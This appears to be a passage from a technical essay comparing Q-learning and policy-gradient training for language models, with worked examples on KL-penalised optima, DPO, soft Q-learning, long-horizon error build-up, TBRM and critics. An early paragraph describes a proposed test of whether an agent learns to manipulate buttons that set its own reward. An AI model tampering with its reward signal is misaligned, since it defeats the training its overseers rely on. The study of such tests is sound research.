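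The critic complicates the comparison because it shares its layers with the policy and trains them to predict reward. The experiment would therefore need two policy-gradient agents, one with a shared critic and one without. If only the agent with the critic behaved like the Q-learner, the similarity would probably come from learning to predict reward rather than from using the predictions to choose actions.

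Giving both agents the same data is harder. If each agent collects its own experience, a small early difference can lead them to different parts of the maze. Training both on recorded episodes avoids this, but suits Q-learning better. A policy-gradient method has to reweight the recorded actions by how likely its current policy is to take them. If a recorded episode contains ten random moves, each made with probability 0.25, and the current policy gives each of them 0.9, that episode gets a weight of 3.6¹⁰, or about 366,000. A few such episodes can dominate training. Running the experiment with both self-collected and recorded data would show whether a difference between the agents depends on who collected the data.

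Each version would also need several random seeds. If Q-learners and policy-gradient agents differed from each other no more than two PPO agents with different seeds do, that would favour the view that the rest of training matters more than the learning rule, at least in these mazes. If Q-learners trained on red crosses consistently went for red objects instead of crosses, the learning rule would have changed what they aimed at. The agents would need to choose with similar randomness, since a greedy agent can turn a slight preference into the same choice every time.

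Preferences between objects don't reveal whether an agent would pursue reward itself. A design that Charlie Steiner proposed in the replies to Turner's essay would be a better test of that. An agent does a simple task near its starting point, and an automatic system elsewhere on the grid then sets a row of buttons whose pattern determines the reward. The pattern matches the agent's success at the task 99 per cent of the time. Steiner predicted that an agent trained by gradient descent through its whole network would learn the task but never learn to work the buttons if random presses usually led to a very bad reward. If random presses did little harm, he expected a sizeable fraction of agents to learn to use the buttons. To compare the two learning rules, the test would need to give both agents the same rate of random moves, because otherwise the Q-learner might find the buttons first merely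 by exploring more.

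## The argument that the two methods are nearly the same

An experiment that changed only the learning rule might find no difference between the agents. If both methods use a KL penalty, they have the same best policy, and a policy network's outputs match Q-values up to a constant in each state. Under stricter conditions, their average updates also match. If this carried over to real training, a language model trained with PPO would contain much the same information as a Q-network, and the choice of learning rule would matter little.

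### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose an agent in a single state knows the Q-value of each action and pays a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference policy π₀. It wants a policy π that maximises the average, over its own choices, of

Q(a) − β log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence between the two policies. To find the best policy, define

V = β log Σ π₀(a) exp( Q(a) / β )

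π*(a) = π₀(a) exp( (Q(a) − V) / β )

The first line sets V so that the probabilities in the second add up to 1. Taking logs of the second line gives

β log( π*(a) / π₀(a) ) = Q(a) − V

Substituting this for Q(a) in the agent's objective gives V minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π* is the best policy, and V is the score it achieves. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) derive the result this way in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*.

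If two tokens each have a reference probability of 0.5, their Q-values are 2 and 1, and β = 1, then V = log(0.5e² + 0.5e) ≈ 1.62, and the best policy picks the first token with probability 0.73. Each token's log-ratio equals its Q-value minus V: log(0.73/0.5) ≈ 0.38 = 2 − 1.62 for the first token, and −0.62 = 1 − 1.62 for the second. Always picking the first token would earn more reward but would score only 1.31 after the penalty. Keeping the reference policy would score 1.5, compared with 1.62 for the best policy.

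| β | V | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.52 |

In a longer task, an action's Q-value also includes the penalties the agent will incur in later states. The only change to the Q-learning target is that V(s′) replaces the maximum over next actions, which gives r + γV(s′). This variant is called soft Q-learning. In the two-state task, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, state B has a V of 2.36 instead of 3, because the agent still goes down about 5 per cent of the time and incurs a penalty for favouring "up". The soft Q-value of "right" is therefore 2.12 instead of 2.7, and the agent goes right with probability 0.75. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) points out that ordinary Q-learning is the limit as β goes to zero, where V becomes the maximum.

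### When the updates match

Schulman and colleagues also compared the updates the two methods make, which can differ even when the methods have the same optimum. They wrote a Q-network's output as V + β log(π/π₀), which is always possible, and substituted this into the squared error that Q-learning minimises. If the agent samples its actions from the current policy, the average update has two parts. One is β times the policy gradient for the penalised reward. The other trains V to predict the penalised return, as a critic would.

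The two-token example shows the split. Both forecasts start at zero, so each token has probability 0.5, and the rewards are 2 and 1. On average, each forecast changes by the product of the step size α, the token's probability and the forecast's error.

| Average change in output | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient part | +0.25α | −0.25α |
| Value-fitting part | +0.75α | +0.75α |
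| Whole Q-learning update | +1.00α | +0.50α |

The policy depends only on the gap between the two outputs, and this gap grows by 0.5α with or without the value-fitting part. Schulman and colleagues offered the result as a partial explanation of why Q-learning can work well even though the Q-values it learns are often very inaccurate. If Q-learning's updates are policy-gradient updates in another form, it can improve the policy without learning accurate values.

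They tested whether the two methods behave alike on Atari games by changing only the update rule in A2C, a synchronous version of A3C. The two versions' learning curves were almost identical in most games, and the Q-learner needed neither a target network nor a schedule of random exploration. However, the exact equivalence requires the value-fitting part of the update to have a weight of 1/β relative to the policy part. They set β to 0.01, which gives a weight of 100, whereas A2C normally uses 0.5. A weight of 100 made both methods unstable, so they rescaled the Q-learner's gradients to match A2C's usual settings. The experiment therefore shows that a Q-learning update modified in this way behaves like A2C.

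A second experiment replaced the maximum in DQN's target with a soft version. Adding a bonus for random behaviour seemed to work slightly better than standard DQN, while a KL penalty against equal probabilities worked worse. The bonus differs from the penalty only by a positive constant reward per step, which encourages longer episodes. In theory, the two are nearly interchangeable, but the difference between them was large in these games.

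Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a relation that holds along any sequence of actions, including bad ones. Add up the discounted rewards on a path and subtract β times the discounted log-ratios. At the penalised optimum, the result is the starting state's value minus the discounted value of the state where the path stops. In the two-state task every path runs to the end of the episode, where the value is zero, so all three paths must give the value of A:

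| Path from A | Discounted reward | Discounted log-ratios | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | −0.71 | 1.71 |
| right, up | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| right, down | 0 | −1.71 | 1.71 |

The worst path yields no reward, but the best policy is so unlikely to take it that the log-ratios make up the difference. Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse, that if a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step relation for every state and action, both are optimal. Their algorithm, path consistency learning, trains the policy and value function to reduce any mismatch, using both stored and new episodes. Ordinary Q-learning has no sound equivalent for long paths, because the rewards that follow a poor action are unrelated to the value of acting optimally.

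In one version of the algorithm, a single set of Q-values gives both the policy and the state values, so there is no separate critic. When paths are one step long, this version is a form of soft Q-learning. The version with a separate critic becomes a slight variation of A2C if β goes to zero and the agent stops using stored episodes. Q-learning and actor-critic methods are therefore the same family of algorithms with different settings.

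### A language model as a Q-function

A language model's softmax turns raw scores, called logits, into token probabilities. The formula for the best penalised policy is also a softmax, which suggests treating the logits as Q-values. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred.

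DPO uses the relation between log-ratios and rewards. With no discounting, adding up β times the log-ratios of an answer's tokens gives the answer's total reward minus the value of the prompt. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels and DPO can train the policy without a separate reward model. If the two tokens above were complete answers, their log-ratios would differ by 0.38 + 0.62 = 1, which is also the difference between their rewards. A standard model of human choice then predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73 per cent of the time.

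Rafailov and colleagues concluded that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Their Q-values include the log of the reference probability, so the reference drops out of the formula for the policy and the logits can serve as Q-values directly. Given any set of logits, one can compute a value for each state, then solve for the rewards that make these Q-values correct. This works even for a network with random weights, so the result alone doesn't show that a model has learned to forecast anything.

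Rafailov and colleagues found some evidence that DPO training puts useful information into the log-ratios. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, a much higher salary and a management position. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model identified the tokens containing the errors, although people had compared only whole answers during training. This was a qualitative result on a handful of examples, and they called for a larger study.

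They also used beam search, which keeps several likely partial answers instead of one. If log-ratios measure advantages, searching for likely answers should also find answers with high reward. On 256 test prompts, keeping five partial answers improved the win rate against people's preferred summaries by 10–15 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more made the answers much longer and lowered the win rate, which resembles what happens when a search exploits errors in a learned reward. The results matched the prediction, but the comparison covered only DPO models, so it doesn't show that preference training caused the gain.

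Later papers extend the claim to models trained only to imitate text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that maximising the probability of an expert's tokens also maximises the objective of IQ-Learn, a method that infers Q-values from demonstrations. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) derives a similar result, in which each logit equals a Q-value plus a term C(s) that depends only on the state. *LC-ERD* (2026) treats the logits and the soft Q-values as identical, on the grounds that the two training objectives have the same set of optimal solutions. But adding a constant to all the logits in a state gives another optimal solution, so training on text cannot determine which of these solutions is the true Q-values.

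Adding 10 to both outputs in the two-token example leaves the probabilities unchanged, as it would with any softmax. The Q-values become 12 and 11, and V rises from 1.62 to 11.62, so the advantages are still 0.38 and −0.62. If the reference policy and β are known, a policy determines the advantages of its actions relative to V, but not their Q-values.

This kind of shift also changes the rewards that the Q-values imply. Adding 10 to both Q-values in state B of the two-state task gives 13 for "up" and 10 for "down". For these to be correct, the two actions would have to earn rewards of 13 and 10, and going right in A would have to earn −9. "Right, up" would still have a return of −9 + 0.9 × 13 = 2.7, and the best policy would be the same under both sets of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards can be shifted in this way, and prove that all the shifted versions imply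 the same preferences between answers. Anyone who knows the real rewards can recover the value of A from a single path, as in the table of paths above, but the policy alone doesn't contain that value, which limits what an observer can learn about expected reward from the policy's logits.

### Value in training without a critic

Another argument for similarity is that policy-gradient models need values in order to learn, even if they don't need them in order to act. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) make this argument in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, which is about models of animal and human behaviour. They are responding to researchers who doubt that brains represent the values of actions, and who prefer policy-gradient models because these seem to do without values.

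The return in a REINFORCE update is an estimate of the action's Q-value from a single episode. If the update used the immediate reward instead, the agent would generally learn the wrong policy. In the two-state task, going right gives an immediate reward of 0 and going left gives 1, so the agent would learn to go left. Fox and Loewenstein describe the estimates in REINFORCE as "volatile", because the agent uses each one for an update and then discards it. Q-learning instead stores its value estimates and works out a policy from them whenever the agent has to act.

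This is a strong objection to calling policy-gradient learning "value-free". But Fox and Loewenstein count the whole learning algorithm as the agent, including the part that computes returns. A deployed language model is usually just the trained network. If the values existed only during the training updates, the network does not have to contain a forecast of reward.

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) ask why methods without a learned critic, such as GRPO, can train language models on long answers. They hypothesise that backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each weight, already carries information about value.

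At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Backpropagation calculates how small changes to that state would affect the training objective, including its terms for later tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues first consider an idealised model in which actions vary continuously, every step is differentiable, and all randomness comes from outside noise. In this model, the signal passed back to a state equals, on average, the gradient of the value function, which gives the direction in which to move the state to raise the expected return. They show that PPO and GRPO updates have this form in the idealised model.

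Real language models choose discrete tokens, and backpropagation can't pass through such a choice. It can still pass through attention, the mechanism by which later tokens draw on earlier hidden states. The resulting gradient omits the effect that changing a hidden state would have on which token the model picks. Asadulaev and colleagues bound this missing part at each step by a constant times √(H / log N), where H is the entropy of the model's choice (a measure of its randomness) and N is the vocabulary size. Cutting the entropy to a hundredth cuts the bound to a tenth. The errors can build up over a long answer, so the approximation is most accurate when the model is nearly certain of most tokens.

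They tested the idea on checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, saved at intervals during pretraining. They then trained each checkpoint for 10 to 30 GRPO updates to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. For each checkpoint, they multiplied the strength of the value-gradient signal by an estimate of how much reward the model could still gain. This score had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual improvement. Combined with the checkpoint's starting reward, it had a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward.

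Asadulaev and colleagues call the set-up partly toy-like. The reward was the probability of one correct token, so the test didn't cover the hardest part of the hypothesis, how credit gets back across hundreds of tokens. Even if the hypothesis is right, the signal exists in the backward pass, which runs only during training. A gradient of value also doesn't show how high the value is, since adding 10 to every state's value would leave the gradient unchanged.

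### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalence holds only with the penalty. At β = 0.01, the best policy in the two-token example still encodes the difference of 1 between the Q-values, by giving the second token a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. At β = 0, that probability is exactly zero and the policy no longer encodes the size of the difference, though a Q-network would still output 2 and 1.

The argument also depends on where the data come from. Suppose the first token earns a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1, but the first makes up only 10 per cent of a fixed dataset. Q-learning with a separate forecast for each token still learns the correct rewards, because each forecast stops changing once it is correct. Without a correction for sampling, REINFORCE weights each token by its frequency times its reward, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so it eventually gives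 a higher probability to the worse token. Fresh or reweighted data would avoid this.

The two methods can also learn different policies when the network can't represent the Q-values. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and outputs w for the first token and −w for the second. Trained with policy gradients at β = 1, it can reach the ideal probability of 0.73, at w = 0.5. Trained by soft Q-learning on its own choices, it has to approximate the Q-values 2 and 1 with w and −w. Its average update reaches zero at w ≈ 1.94, where it picks the first token 98 per cent of the time. The soft Q-learning update still splits into a policy-gradient part and a value-fitting part, as Schulman and colleagues found, but both parts now change the same weight, so fitting the values distorts the policy.

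Convergence proofs for language models rule out such cases by assumption. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* that training logits as Q-values reaches the penalised optimum, assuming that the network can represent the solution. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) states a similar condition for fitting a policy's log-probabilities to their ideal values, and adds that the normalising constant must be known precisely. For a language model, that constant is a sum over every possible answer, rather than the two terms needed for two tokens.

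The methods in common use are also less alike than those in the proofs. Schulman and colleagues matched soft Q-learning with an actor-critic method that uses the same multi-step targets. DQN and GRPO don't match in this way, because DQN bootstraps after a single step and GRPO uses the return of the whole answer.

GRPO's optimum can differ as well. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the policies GRPO settles on combine rewards and reference probabilities differently from the exponential formula. Under that formula, doubling the rewards in the two-token example to 4 and 2 raises the odds on the first token from 2.7 to 7.4. But GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation when it computes advantages. The standard deviation doubles too, so the advantages stay the same and the policy doesn't change.

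The equivalence proves that two agents at the same penalised optimum in every state will behave identically, whichever rule trained them. But the dispute about aims concerns situations outside training, where neither rule has corrected the network's outputs, and two networks that agree on every training state can still generalise differently. In the Atari experiment, the Q-learner used A2C's network, and Schulman and colleagues assembled its Q-values from the policy and critic outputs. Its similarity to A2C is therefore weak evidence about how a standard DQN would compare with a language model that never had a critic.

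## Why language models are trained with policy gradients, and whether Q-learning can scale

Two methods with the same best policy can still differ in how efficiently and reliably they reach it. Published reinforcement learning work on language models relies almost entirely on policy gradients, partly because they are unusually easy to use with language models and partly because Q-learning has trouble with long tasks.

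### Why policy gradients suit language models

A pretrained language model is already a policy, so a policy-gradient method can adjust its probabilities straight away. Q-learning needs forecasts of reward, which a model trained only to predict text doesn't supply. Developers have to add an output for these forecasts or retrain the model's logits to serve as Q-values.

Language models can also produce fresh data quickly. A model can write many answers to one prompt in parallel and start again from the same prompt each time. A robot acts in real time, and somebody has to reset it after each attempt. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a 2025 essay, the reinforcement-learning researcher Seohong Park estimates that a robot would need months to collect as many samples as developers use to train a language model by reinforcement learning. On-policy methods, which discard their data after each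 round, are therefore much more practical for language models than for robots.

Many answers are easy to score as a whole, because a program can check the result of a maths problem or run tests on code. GRPO needs only one score per answer, which it applies to every token at once. One-step Q-learning would have to pass the score back one token at a time, so in an answer of 2,000 tokens, the forecast for the first token would depend on a chain of 2,000 updates.

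These conditions reverse the usual ranking of methods. In other applications, researchers tend to prefer value-based and actor-critic methods because pure policy gradients are noisy. Yang and colleagues point out that a language-model developer can reduce the noise by sampling more answers, and that a full-sized critic doubles the memory needed. ReMax, an early method without a critic, used the reward of one greedily chosen answer as its baseline. It used half as much memory as PPO and ran twice as fast, with equally good results. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes some of PPO's instability on long reasoning tasks to the critic's inaccurate value estimates.

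Methods such as SAC, in which the policy learns by following the gradient of a Q-network, remain unexplored for language models. They would require backpropagation through a second large network. The versions for discrete actions also assume a small set of actions, but a language model chooses among 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

### What developers disclose

DeepSeek disclosed its training method when it released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company first applied GRPO to its V3 base model, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format and no supervised examples of reasoning. Liu and colleagues list a score of 71.0 per cent for the resulting model, R1-Zero, on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 39.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

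Other developers have published variations on the same approach. *APPO* (2026) attributes DAPO, which addresses instability in GRPO, to ByteDance, and CISPO to MiniMax's M1 project. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a research agent trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT, but its description of the later reasoning model o1 is less specific. According to the 2026 introduction *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (not the 2017 survey of the same name), o1's system card refers to large-scale reinforcement learning, which could mean either learning rule. Liu and colleagues also list Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and 4 among the models that use reinforcement learning for reasoning, but that doesn't identify the algorithm either. The evidence that PPO and GRPO dominate therefore covers only published methods. A developer that keeps its training private could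 be using something else, although it would have the same practical reasons to prefer policy gradients.

### Errors that build up over long tasks

Park argues that current Q-learning algorithms don't scale to tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He blames bootstrapping, because an error in a forecast near the end of a task passes into the forecasts for all earlier steps, and each update can add a new error.

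Suppose a task pays a reward of 1 at the end, there is no discounting, and each forecast settles 0.01 above its target. The last forecast is 1.01, the one before it is 1.02, and so on. With 50-step targets, the errors pass through far fewer updates:

| Steps from the end | True value | One-step forecast | 50-step forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11.00 | 1.20 |

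An agent 100 steps from the end would turn down an immediate reward of 1.5 because it expects 2.00 from continuing. More data or a larger network could reduce the error per update, but that error would have to keep shrinking as tasks got longer. To keep the total error at 0.1, the error per update would have to be 0.001 for a task of 100 steps and 0.0001 for one of 1,000.

Real errors vary in sign and partly cancel. If errors of about 0.01 were independent and as often negative as positive, they would typically add up to 0.1 over 100 steps instead of 1. The maximum in the Q-learning target reduces this cancelling because it tends to select forecasts that are too high. If two actions are both worth 1, and each forecast is equally likely to be 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low, the larger forecast is too high three times out of four. The target is then too high by 0.005 on average, even though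 neither forecast is biased.

Discounting limits the build-up of errors but makes distant rewards count for little. With γ at 0.99, the total error in the example can't exceed 1, but a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth only 0.00004. Park thinks this build-up is the main reason researchers almost never set γ above 0.999.

REINFORCE avoids the problem because it doesn't bootstrap, and actor-critic methods such as PPO can use enough real rewards in each update to avoid a long chain of one-step updates.

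Park also cites the record of large projects. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero learned board games with tree search and without bootstrapped targets, OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 with PPO, and language models use PPO and GRPO. He knows of no success on a similar scale with one-step bootstrapping, and invites readers to name one. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because on-policy methods work best with plentiful fresh data, which games and language models both provide. Park works mainly on off-policy learning and remains optimistic about it.

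### Experiments with up to a billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They used four of the hardest simulated robot tasks in OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded behaviour. In one task, a robot arm moves cubes into position. In two others, it solves versions of Lights Out, a puzzle about switching off a grid of lights. In the fourth, a humanoid finds its way through a giant maze. The tasks can take more than 1,000 time steps.

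The agents learned from recordings of scripted behaviour, such as moving random cubes or pressing random buttons. The datasets contained from one million to one billion transitions (single recorded steps), whereas earlier research typically used about a million. Park and colleagues gave the agents exact descriptions of each state instead of images, and used only goals similar to those in the data. If the agents failed, poor vision or missing data was therefore unlikely to be the cause.

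The experiments tested four standard methods. IQL and SAC+BC learn values by bootstrapping, CRL learns values without it, and flow BC imitates the recordings without learning values. Even with a billion transitions, all four failed completely on the cubes, and their success rates on the other tasks often levelled off far below 100 per cent. Making the SAC+BC network 35 times larger, at 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks but did not solve them. Nine further sets of experiments, with changes to learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, found no general remedy.

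The failure of flow BC complicates Park's explanation, because flow BC only imitates and has no bootstrapped targets. Park and colleagues propose a second reason that long tasks are difficult. Even if an agent knew every Q-value exactly, its policy would still have to learn which action leads towards a distant goal, and in a maze this can depend on the whole layout. A policy-gradient agent would face the same difficulty.

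A simpler experiment separates the two problems. In a task called combination lock, the agent moves through a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves it forward one state, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the end. Park and colleagues trained DQN on this task with one-step and 64-step targets, using locks of 256 to 4,096 states. In the longest lock, carrying information from the end to the start takes 4,096 successive one-step updates, but only 64 successive 64-step updates.

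As the locks got longer, one-step DQN's success rate fell faster than the other version's. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step forecasts were much further from the true Q-values, and their errors grew with distance from the end. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all. Because both versions had the same correct Q-values to learn, these results are strong evidence that errors build up.

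Shortening the horizon also helped on the robot tasks. Replacing one-step targets with n-step targets in SAC+BC, while keeping the network the same size, substantially improved its scaling and final success rate on many of them. A separate change shortened the policy's horizon by having the agent first choose a subgoal a short way ahead, then the actions to reach it. This helped even with pure imitation, though on different tasks, and it was hard to make any progress on the cube task without it.

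Park and colleagues combined both changes in a method called SHARSA. One part of the agent, trained by imitation, proposes several subgoals, and a value function trained with a multi-step form of Sarsa picks the best. Another part imitates the recorded actions that lead to such subgoals. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made meaningful progress on all four tasks, and neither mastered all four. Dividing a task into longer pieces reduces the number of updates only by a constant factor, so the number still grows with the length of the task. Multi-step targets also rely on the recorded actions being nearly optimal within each piece.

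The main experiments did not include a policy-gradient method, so they can't show that one would have done better on the same recordings. A policy-gradient method would have had its own problem, because the recorded actions came from a policy other than the one being trained.

### More data, more tasks and longer tasks

Research on scaling laws is more encouraging about value-based learning. Across several kinds of simulated control task, the data an agent needs to reach a given score falls as a power law in the number of updates it makes per new step of data. The best batch size and learning rate also change predictably. Researchers can therefore use small experiments to decide how to divide a larger budget between collecting data and computing. These settings matter because value-based agents reuse data heavily. In simulated robot tasks, an agent may train on its earliest data about 2,700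 times.

These results are compatible with Park's claim because they concern the data and computation needed to reach a given score on a task of a given length. Park distinguishes width, the ability of one model to learn more tasks, from depth, the ability to learn harder and longer ones, and accepts that earlier studies showed scaling in width. Finding a scaling law for depth would require varying a task's length while keeping everything else the same, as the combination lock does, and measuring how fast the required data and computation grow. If they grew roughly in proportion to length, long tasks would take a lot of data and computation but would still be feasible for Q-learning.

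### Q-learning for language models

Researchers have applied Q-learning to language models in two ways. Some train a separate value function and use it to steer a model whose weights stay fixed. Others train the model's own logits as Q-values.

ILQL (Snell and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of steering. It learns Q-values from a fixed set of recorded text and rewards, and guards against high Q-values for tokens that the data don't support. When the model writes, ILQL adjusts the model's logits to favour tokens with higher Q-values. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snell and colleagues had trouble with this last step, because extracting a policy from the value head, the added output that predicts reward, made the language model unstable. Yang and colleagues list ILQL among the methods with more stable training, but a model that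 trains stably can still behave unstably when Q-values are used to choose its tokens.

Anand and colleagues add that the cause of such instability is hard to study because the policy is only implicit in the Q-values. They instead used policy gradients to train programming models on 8,321 recorded programs. They expected these programs to be close to what the models would write themselves, because people wrote both the programs and the models' pretraining data. The smallest model's success rate on a set of simple Python problems rose by 48 per cent. But learning from fixed data is risky with policy gradients too. At one learning rate, the same model peaked after four passes through the data and solved none of the problems by the seventh, and longer training caused similar collapses in the other models.

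Q-sharp, a more recent steering method, learns the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average, as Yang and colleagues describe. This is useful because of the KL penalty. When the reward comes only at the end of an answer and there is no discounting, the optimal penalised Q-value of a token is

Q = β log( average of exp(R/β) )

where the average is over the ways in which the original model might finish the answer. The average reward alone isn't generally enough to calculate this. Once the Q-values are known, adding Q/β to the original logits gives the best penalised policy.

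Suppose the original model picks token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1, and then succeeds 20 per cent of the time after A and 80 per cent of the time after B. With a reward of 1 for success and β at 0.1, the Q-values are 0.84 for A and 0.98 for B. Steering raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.31. The change is modest because steering also improves the tokens that follow, so either choice can now lead to a correct answer, although reaching one after A requires a larger departure from the original model.

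A system steered this way uses explicit reward forecasts whenever it generates text, unlike one trained with GRPO. Yang and colleagues say that Q-sharp trains stably and that it provably converges under mild assumptions.

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization, or TBRM, needs no separate value network. Yuan and colleagues train the logits as Q-values, but replace the usual chain of token-by-token targets with one squared error for the whole answer:

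( logit of first token + Σ log π(later tokens) − r/β − log π₀(answer) )²

Here r is the reward for the answer and π₀(answer) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The formula comes from adding up the soft Q-learning error at every token. Each logit should equal the value of the next state plus the token's reward, modified to include the log of the reference probability. Since a token's log-probability is its logit minus the value of its state, the sum can be written with log-probabilities in place of the values between the first token and the last.

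Suppose β is 1, the first logit is −0.5, the later log-probabilities add up to −2, and the reference model's log-probability for the answer is −3. If the answer is correct and earns a reward of 1, the expression inside the brackets is −0.5, and training makes the answer more likely. If the reward is 0, the expression is +0.5, and training makes the answer less likely. The update doesn't require a reward for each token or a target based on a network's prediction at a later step.

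Yuan and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on about 17,400 maths problems, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives average accuracy across six benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training | Answers per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
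| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

TBRM scored slightly higher overall in each matched comparison, though PPO and GRPO scored higher on some individual benchmarks. The overall differences were about one point, which is small compared with the gains from any of the methods. TBRM had a larger advantage in memory and training speed. On the 7-billion-parameter model, TBRM with one answer per prompt used a third less memory than PPO and trained 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four answers per prompt.

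In theory, TBRM can also learn from another policy's answers. Yuan and colleagues prove that its error depends on mismatches between the policies at individual states, rather than on the ratio of their probabilities for a whole answer. That ratio can become very large because small differences multiply with each token. If one policy gave each token a probability 1 per cent higher than the other, the probabilities of a 2,048-token answer would differ by a factor of about 700 million. However, their experiments used fresh answers from the current model. With fresh answers, the TBRM update is on average a policy-gradient update plus a value-fitting part, as with soft Q-learning, so its success is little evidence that it can learn from old data. The trained model also picks tokens by the same softmax as any other language model.

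### The return of critics

Policy-gradient training can also make more use of values. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and it has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. A critic can evaluate an answer token by token and doesn't need a group. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a paper from Mistral AI, proposes two ways to make critics more accurate.

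The first is to give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer. They call the result a privileged value function. Suppose a model filling in a Sudoku grid has an even chance of success until it writes a wrong digit that makes success impossible. A critic given the solution lowers its forecast from 0.5 to 0, so the wrong digit gets an advantage of −0.5 and every later token gets 0. Without the solution, a critic would almost have to solve the puzzle to detect the mistake.

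The extra information doesn't bias the policy's updates as long as it doesn't depend on the tokens the policy is about to choose. A solution prepared in advance meets this condition, as do other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, but the current answer's later tokens and reward do not.

The second proposal, TETHER, sets the baseline to a weighted average of the critic's forecast and the average reward of the other answers in the group. If those answers averaged 0.5, the critic's forecast is 0.9, and the critic's weight is 0.25, the baseline is 0.6. A correct answer with a reward of 1 then gets an advantage of 0.4 at that token. An untrained critic does little harm because its weight starts at zero, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts the weight towards the value that would have best predicted the rewards.

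Venkatraman and colleagues tested these ideas mainly on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO's group average as the main baseline. An ordinary critic beat the group average on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning problems, but did slightly worse at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs and clearly worse at Sudoku. The privileged critic beat the group average on all three, and its largest gain over the ordinary critic was at Sudoku. For the program task, the only extra information the privileged critic was given was the other answers and their rewards.

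TETHER beat the ordinary critic on every task. It also beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and on formal mathematical proofs, where the researchers used a Qwen3.5 model of the same size. It matched the group average on the program task and did worse than it at Sudoku. Each comparison used only two or three random seeds. The methods with a critic also used extra computation, so the experiments don't show which method gives the best results for a fixed amount of computation.

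The critics in these experiments learned from the final rewards, without bootstrapping. In a further test on Reasoning Gym, Venkatraman and colleagues let later forecasts slightly influence the policy's advantages. A setting called λ controls this influence, and at λ = 1 the advantage is the actual reward minus the current forecast. With λ lowered to 0.999888, the final reward kept about 40 per cent of its direct weight at the first token of an 8,192-token answer. This small change significantly improved the results with both ordinary and privileged critics. DeepSeek tried λ values of 1 and 0.95 for R1, and at 0.95 the weight would be less than 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The poor reputation of critics may therefore come partly from settings that suit much shorter tasks.

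Critics also seem to need separate training before the policy starts to change. Venkatraman and colleagues trained theirs for 20 steps first, and *EasyPPO* (2026), which also aims to stabilise critics, lists a warm-up of 30 steps. Using a critic doesn't turn policy-gradient training into Q-learning, because the finished model still generates text without the critic.

### What would show that Q-learning can replace policy gradients

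A convincing test would use a task in which a language model makes hundreds of decisions before it receives a reward, such as repairing a large program. One copy of the model would learn by Q-learning, mostly from stored attempts, and another by well-tuned PPO or GRPO, from fresh attempts. Both would use the same total compute, including the compute for generating attempts and running any critic. Q-learning would be a realistic replacement if it matched the policy-gradient method and continued to do so on longer tasks and with larger models.

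A third copy should learn by policy gradient from the same stored attempts as the Q-learner. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from reusing data rather than from the learning rule. If the Q-learner kept improving while the third copy collapsed, as the programming models of Anand and colleagues did, the learning rule would explain the difference. The Q-learner would also have to stay stable when it uses its forecasts to choose tokens, which was the difficulty with ILQL.

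## What agents learn when their actions are overridden or predicted

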